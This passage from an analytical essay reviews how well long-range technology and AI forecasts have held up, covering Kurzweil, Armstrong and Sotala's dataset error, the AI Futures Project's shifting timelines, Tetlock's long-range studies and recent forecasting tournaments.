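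Kott and Perconti's test was easier to pass than the one Fye and colleagues used. A technology counted if any advanced country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental version in use, even if it wasn't widely adopted. It also counted no matter how early it arrived. If a weapon forecast in 1996 for 2020 appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would record a success, but Fye and colleagues would record a failure because 2005 is outside their window of 2013 to 2027. The 76 percent and the 14 percent therefore can't be compared directly.

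| Collection | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright: 100 innovations | Up to 33 years | Average rating of "good prediction" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon around the named year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti: 81 forecasts | 20–30 years | Technology existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

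Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981 experts predicted that nine developments would occur within thirty years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18 (72 percent), but someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

The most useful result may be that forecasts were more accurate in some fields than in others. In Kott and Perconti's data, forecasts about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armor averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap. He suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting cheaper and more powerful, so they had a steady trend to extend.

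Human-level AI is an information technology, so this result is somewhat encouraging for forecasts of it. It is less encouraging for Kurzweil's later date, because the merger he expects also depends on medicine and nanotechnology, where his own record is weakest. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who looked back in 2020 thought that his software predictions had done much better than those about hardware and biology. Even for software, the old successes were mostly forecasts of continuing trends, such as cheaper computers, which is different from forecasting that computers will acquire an ability no machine has had.

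### Why the records teach so little

In 2018 Mullins did a follow-up study of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy. She registered her method in advance, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the work, still found the results hard to learn from. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) explains why studies of long-range forecasts keep running into this problem.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was for "high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might mean a program that plays chess well or one that does everything a clever person can. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. Mullins had to test a 1967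 forecast that 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 against two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people 15 and over.

Forecasters also seldom said how sure they were, so nobody can tell whether a 50 percent hit rate reflects good calibration or gross overconfidence. To count hits, Kott and Perconti deleted qualifiers, changing "it is possible" to "will", which removed most of the evidence about the forecasters' confidence.

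A hit rate means little without a baseline, because anyone can be right nearly every time by predicting the obvious. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, according to Luu, largely by betting against people who expected something dramatic. A good baseline would be a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, or a simple extension of the trend. Muehlhauser found that old studies almost never include a baseline, and he was not convinced by the comparisons with random guessing that Fye and Mullins later made.

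Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. In the best-known exercises Luu looked at, nobody connected with the original work went back to check the results. A futurist who doesn't expect to be checked can gain more from an exciting prediction than from an accurate one. Luu says the usual result is that an author makes hundreds of predictions and later advertises the twenty that came true.

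Muehlhauser adds two problems that affect the lessons drawn from these studies more than the accuracy scores. None of the studies assigned forecasters to methods at random, so quantitative methods may have done better because they were used on easier questions. A trend on a graph is easier to measure and predict than a breakthrough. It is also unclear how well conclusions about satellites or farm sizes apply to other subjects. Philip Tetlock's studies of expert judgment avoid most of these faults, but when Muehlhauser wrote, few of their published results covered forecasts made ten years ahead.

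These obstacles weaken the case against long-range forecasting as much as the case for it. A low hit rate on vague predictions with no stated confidence doesn't prove that a careful forecaster would fail, but there is also no record showing that dates set decades ahead are reliable.

### Wrong about whether, or wrong about when

A dated forecast can fail because the event never happens or because it happens in another year, and most of these studies don't separate the two. On Albright's scale a 3 meant "not yet", but a forecast averaging 3 counted as a failure, as did one averaging 5. Most of the predictions that Arb scored had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Of the 458 predictions in its table, only 25 were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Eleven of those were right, seven were wrong and seven were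 ambiguous.

Some of Kurzweil's misses look like errors of timing. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. Armstrong proposed checking the predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, and in 2039, in case things take twice as long as he expects. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted a singularity in 2045, forty years ahead. A ten-year delay would move it to 2055, while doubling the wait would move it to 2085.

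If predictions get credit for coming true late, the share that have "come true by now" can hardly fall, however poor the original dates were, because technologies rarely disappear once they exist. Forecasters sometimes also postpone their dates. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, Luu notes, he expected this by 2029, which was thirteen years away.

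Forecasters can also get a trend right and its consequences wrong. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Instead, people bought mobile phones. Similarly, someone could predict the price of computing in 2045 exactly and still be wrong about what people will do with it.

Most of these studies give plenty of evidence that futurists expected too much too soon, but almost none about how often they expected too little or too late. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Armstrong's volunteers all took things that someone had predicted and checked whether they existed by the deadline. A forecaster who expected something by 2000 therefore got full credit if it arrived in 1975, and lost nothing for failing to mention the World Wide Web. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their own work, because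 a country can suffer as much from a weapon nobody foresaw as from money spent on one that never worked.

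## How have earlier dates for human-level AI held up?

The most famous early dates for human-level AI were decades too soon. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", but in 1985 they could do very little of it. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". By the late 1990s a computer could beat the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation.

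The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast hardware progress well. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both happened early. Virginia Tech built a cluster that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a graphics card for less than $1,000 could match it. But nobody in 2003 knew how to write humanlike software for such a machine, and software still fell short of that twenty years later.

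Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. That period hasn't ended, and several current forecasters expect such intelligence by 2030. But a 25-year range is much easier to get right than a single year, and Vinge didn't say how unlikely he thought a date outside it was.

Simon and Minsky were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Nearly all of them chose twenty years, fifty years or more than fifty, in fairly even numbers. The middle answer pointed to about 2022, 37 years after Simon's deadline.

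### Ninety-five dated predictions

A few famous quotations can't show what forecasters usually said. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Singularity Institute researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it by searching the literature since 1950.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median expert's answer if the source reported a group. Some forecasters gave dates only for weaker AI or for superintelligent AI, and he used those dates unchanged, so the collection mixes forecasts for different levels of AI.

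The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 forecasters, or 36 percent, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their forecasts. One popular explanation is that forecasters prefer dates close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala consider the cluster only weak evidence of such a preference.

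Kurzweil doesn't fit this explanation well. When he first gave his date for human-level AI in 1999, it was thirty years away, and he has kept the same date, which is now three years away. Hassabis and Legg, who name years before 2030, are also now outside the cluster, and people will soon be able to check their forecasts.

### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the large survey of AI researchers, found that Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was based on a spreadsheet error. They had reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that knowing about AI doesn't help anyone predict when human-level AI will arrive.

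In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reports that the public data did not record whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, with options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, matching the number of experts they reported, and both agreed there had been a mistake.

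The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who gave an argument would have counted as a "non-expert". Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups because the collection included several of their predictions. Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group, so the label was related to expertise, but too loosely to support a conclusion about experts.

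Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation and counted again.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years, and their answers were close to those of futurists. That may be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he still saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". The correction removes the evidence that AI researchers' predictions are the same as everyone else's, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate.

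Sarma and colleagues still repeat the original finding in their RAND report of April 2026, ten years after Grace corrected it. They cite it as evidence that nobody can check how well calibrated AI forecasters are, though their main point doesn't depend on it.

### Do people expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Another common suspicion is that forecasters predict human-level AI, or the singularity, will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

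For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the year in which the forecaster could expect to die, and they compared it with the predicted year. If the law held, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, were within five years either way, so the data don't support the law. This test didn't use the misread column, so the error doesn't affect the result.

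The test covers only the claim that people choose a date near the end of their lives. A looser claim, that most people expect to live to see human-level AI, could still be true. That would be weaker evidence of bias, since a young researcher who honestly expects AI in thirty years will expect to see it. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He expects medicine to keep him alive that long, so his case fits the suspicion that people predict what they hope to live to see, but his motive doesn't tell us whether his date is right.

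### How the dates of AI 2027 moved

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts to show how one group's dates change as evidence comes in. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a path to superintelligence in 2027. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The group left the scenario centered on 2027 because that was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

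The table gives Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI, the project's expert-level threshold. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures are approximate because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported a shift of about a year and a half.

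| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | First timeline model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in the model; a trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model completed |
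| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (whole group) | Same range | METR's report on Anthropic |

The new model in the table, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Newspapers then made the change look larger than it was. The group complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old most likely year with a new result based on median inputs, and had presented a result from Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

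Other forecasters moved in the same directions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that people across the AI world adopted earlier dates in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, he recalls, they shifted to later dates than they had held before those models appeared.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions about 2025 and 2026, so its pace can be compared with real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years.

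The results varied a great deal:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had published, which contained an error.

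The overall figure also depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging all the predictions together gave 75 percent, and the median prediction was 84 percent. They graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but they published every prediction with its result and chose the lower average.

By August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, as it had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened.

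The speed-up of AI research due to AI was much further behind the scenario than the other quantities. The group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, so its estimates for later dates also fell. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up itself can hardly have gone from well behind schedule to five months ahead in under three months, so most of the change must have been in the estimate. This suggests that nobody had measured the speed-up well in August, and perhaps not in November either.

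### Sound updating or an unreliable method?

Good forecasters may revise often, but their revisions should be hard to predict, with some going up and others going down. If they give an event a 40 percent chance but expect to raise it to 60 percent next month, they already have a reason to raise it now. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later for nine months and then earlier for ten, which roughly fits this pattern. Sarma and colleagues call the late-2025 revisions "healthy signs" that forecasters respond to evidence. But a forecaster who just followed the current mood would also revise in both directions.

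Lifland's older forecasts look to have held up less well. Between 2021 and April 2025 his median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in sixteen. The run of earlier dates is more striking because a median naturally drifts later as time passes without the event. Lifland says that in 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased toward them. That was sensible, but it seems to have made him slow to accept evidence that AI was advancing quickly.

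Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of the people who changed their minds in November 2026. AI companies had been saying for months that they were accelerating, and he thinks many of these people were making up for not having updated earlier. He agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, while Lifland and colleagues think it likely.

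Some revisions came from changed guesses. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved about eighteen months earlier. One reason was that Kokotajlo and colleagues had reanalyzed METR's data and found that time horizons were doubling faster. Another was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by

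4 × log₂(3) = 6.3 months,

or about a third of the total. It may have been a good judgment, but no measurement had shown that one year was enough.

Kokotajlo's dates have also been steadier than the headlines suggest. From November 2020 to April 2026, every median he gave was between 2027 and the end of 2030, although the first was for a "point of no return", not AGI. The survey date for HLMI, by contrast, moved by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But an error of two or three years matters more as the date gets closer. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was almost five years away. Ten months later, his group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that the same milestone was less than fourteen months away. A government that had planned around the January date would have lost most of its time to prepare.

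Part of that shift may come from a change in what the group forecasts. Since August it has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for a slowdown, so the old and new dates are not fully comparable.

The largest single revision is also the hardest to judge. The August model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied. Either the model was well calibrated and something unlikely happened, or the model was overconfident, or the new estimate of AI's contribution is too high.

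*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues for the last of these, after first endorsing METR's conclusions. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a main cause, but not faster growth in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computation for experiments. If that computation grew at twice its usual rate, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.24 with no extra help from AI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revised forecast, METR thinks other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

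Tadepalli also checks the claimed gains in researchers' productivity by asking what people would give up to keep them. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast. The two companies may differ. The OpenAI figure also leaves out help from older models, since GPT-5.2 was already useful. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is large enough to change the predicted date.

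Even if METR is right, its evidence is about automating AI research, while TED-AI must match the best experts in nearly every field. Many people who expect human-level AI to arrive late think the step from the first to the second will be slow, because AI will need data from outside the laboratory that is hard to collect. METR's report doesn't cover that step, so the return to 2027 is better supported for automated AI research than for human-level AI in general.

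### Do the early failures count against today's forecasts?

Fifteen of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied had failed by 2012. They are weaker evidence than fifteen independent failures would be, because they all failed for the same reason. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so any earlier date was wrong, however good the reasoning behind it. The failures show that confident experts can be badly wrong about AI, but they don't show how often forecasts for 2028 or 2045 will be wrong.

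Some of those forecasts also seemed convincing at the time, which is more worrying. Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. Its organizers, the leading experts on the subject, thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic of the field in the 1960s, should have been less reliable by every reasonable measure, but he turned out to be far closer to the truth. The people who run AI laboratories today are also the best informed, but that alone doesn't make their dates trustworthy.

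Forecasters now have much better evidence than Simon, who was extrapolating from programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. They can measure systems that do paid work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Forecasters can also get feedback sooner. Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be poor at dating AI mainly because they would never learn whether they were right, but the AI 2027 team could start checking its predictions within months. These checks cover the steps toward human-level AI, so a forecaster could be right about every step and still be wrong about when human-level AI arrives.

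Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from hard work and money from progress that needs a new insight. People can schedule the first kind fairly well, but not the second. Their example of the second was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose date nobody in 2012 could predict. The trends are a good guide to the date of human-level AI if it needs only more computation and engineering, but if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, today's forecasters are closer to Simon's position than their data suggest.

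Recent errors have mostly been in the opposite direction from Simon's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters, himself included, underestimated how fast AI would advance over the previous eighteen months. Correcting those forecasts for the optimism of the 1960s would have made them less accurate.

Recent forecasts have been accurate mainly about technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, including chatbots that became agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of the scenario's political and cultural predictions did not. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on. The AI Futures Project's newest dates assume that no government will restrict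 AI research. Such a restriction could delay human-level AI by years and would prevent a fair test of the forecast for 2027.

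## Does good short-range forecasting make a long-range date credible?

There is only weak evidence that forecasters who have been right about AI a year or two ahead deserve more trust when they name a year decades away. Researchers have looked for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range views in two groups of people who forecast AI, and found none in either. Some experts have done well at forecasting political events over a 25-year span, but their questions were much easier than when human-level AI will arrive.

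### Political forecasts one to five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities in the 1980s and published his main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His questions covered about sixty countries. Some were about whether a ruling party would keep its majority, and others were about whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing. The experts also answered questions outside their specialties, which showed how accurate the forecasts of educated non-experts would be.

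Tetlock scored forecasters separately on calibration, where lower is better, and discrimination, where higher is better. The table's scores come from Muehlhauser's article for Open Philanthropy. The figures in parentheses convert them into plainer terms, following Tetlock's guide.

| Forecasters | Horizon | Calibration score (average gap) | Discrimination score (share of variation predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
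| Experts | 1–2 years | 0.023 (15 points) | 0.027 (16%) |
| Experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 (16 points) | 0.021 (13%) |
| Non-experts | 1–2 years | 0.024 (15 points) | 0.023 (14%) |
| Non-experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 (14 points) | 0.021 (13%) |

Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than he had assumed from that remark. The experts lost about a fifth of their discrimination and very little calibration. But even one or two years ahead, they predicted only about a sixth of the variation in outcomes, and at three to five years they were no better than the non-experts.

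Superforecasters did better in Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts were made one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance at picking the right side. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but none of the project's questions ran long enough to check.

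### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

In 2015 Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Some forecasts that Tetlock had collected could not yet be scored. He had asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and the last of these resolved in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) then scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

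Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, because borders and nuclear status change slowly and have known causes.

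The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score from always forecasting the true frequency for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Non-specialists | Always predicting no change | Always giving the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
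| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists' forecasts were impressive even at 25 years, when their error was half that of someone who knew only the true frequency. On average, they gave a 72 percent probability to the countries that declared a bomb within 25 years, and 9 percent to the rest. The specialists on borders were no better than anyone else. Errors about borders also grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons, and by 25 years the border forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the frequency alone.

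This is the best evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it comes from very little data. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, and only fifteen of the forecasters were nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that skeptics can attribute the result to easy questions in a quiet period of history.

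Human-level AI is harder to forecast than either of these. A nuclear specialist in 1997 could compare countries by their reactors, rivals and past weapons programs, and learn from countries that had already built a bomb. Forecasters of human-level AI have no earlier case to show them how long it takes to build. Another 1997 question, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, is a closer parallel because nobody had done so since 1945.

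| Chance of nuclear weapons used in combat within | Nuclear specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far, because no such war had happened by 2022. But their forecasts for 50 and 100 years are almost the same as everyone else's, so the 25-year results don't help anyone choose between long-range forecasts. The ranking on this question also depends on a single event, because a nuclear war before 2007 would have put the specialists behind the non-specialists.

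Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's forecasts for different periods fitted together. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

At a constant rate, a 20 percent chance in five years becomes 67 percent in twenty-five. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates by less than a constant rate implies. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake about AI. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a steady 5 percent chance of arriving each year should give it a 62 percent chance of arriving from 2027 through 2045.

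### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament directly tested whether accurate short-range forecasters hold distinctive long-range views. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

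The AI results surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
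| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

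Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

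The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This weakens the case that a good short-range record makes someone's view of the distant future trustworthy. But a score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which would hide a modest correlation. The institute also compared accuracy with people's views on catastrophe, not with their dates for human-level AI.

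More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

### Newer tests of AI forecasts

People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025 with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, which had run the survey. Most respondents were readers of the AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030.

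| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
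| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory, where they expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI estimates that with a current figure, the forecast would still have been more than a third too low.

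People who expected HLMI by 2030 made short-range forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, so a year of good data did not show which group had the better date. Short-range tests can separate two long-range views only if the views imply different short-range results, and they may not if people disagree about what the benchmarks mean. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, could predict the same scores for next year. They would still disagree about the date, mainly because Erdil thinks AI with high scores would be further from doing people's jobs than Lifland does.

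The LEAP panel predicted slower progress and has been further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to Todd, a panel member who scored the past eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected 32 percent by the end of 2026. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies were already at $100 billion in July.

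In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public most underestimated the speed of AI progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when those leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months. He attributes his own errors partly to placing his early-2025 forecasts halfway between AI's older, slower trend and its newer, faster one, when the faster one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise, since going from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as going from 10 to 20. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

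LEAP's forecasts of time horizons show how a cautious choice of trend produces a slow forecast. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated the longest 80 percent time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

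Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December takes 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. That was the average rate in METR's data since 2019, but the recent rate had been closer to one every four months, which would give 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours. The panel was even more cautious about later years. Its median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, although the older, slower trend would get there in the autumn of 2027. The experts must therefore have expected progress to slow sharply, but it sped up in the first few weeks.

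### How much can one proof show?

The most dramatic test of LEAP's forecasts so far came from mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It is a Millennium Prize Problem with a $1 million reward, according to Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

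Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the logic.

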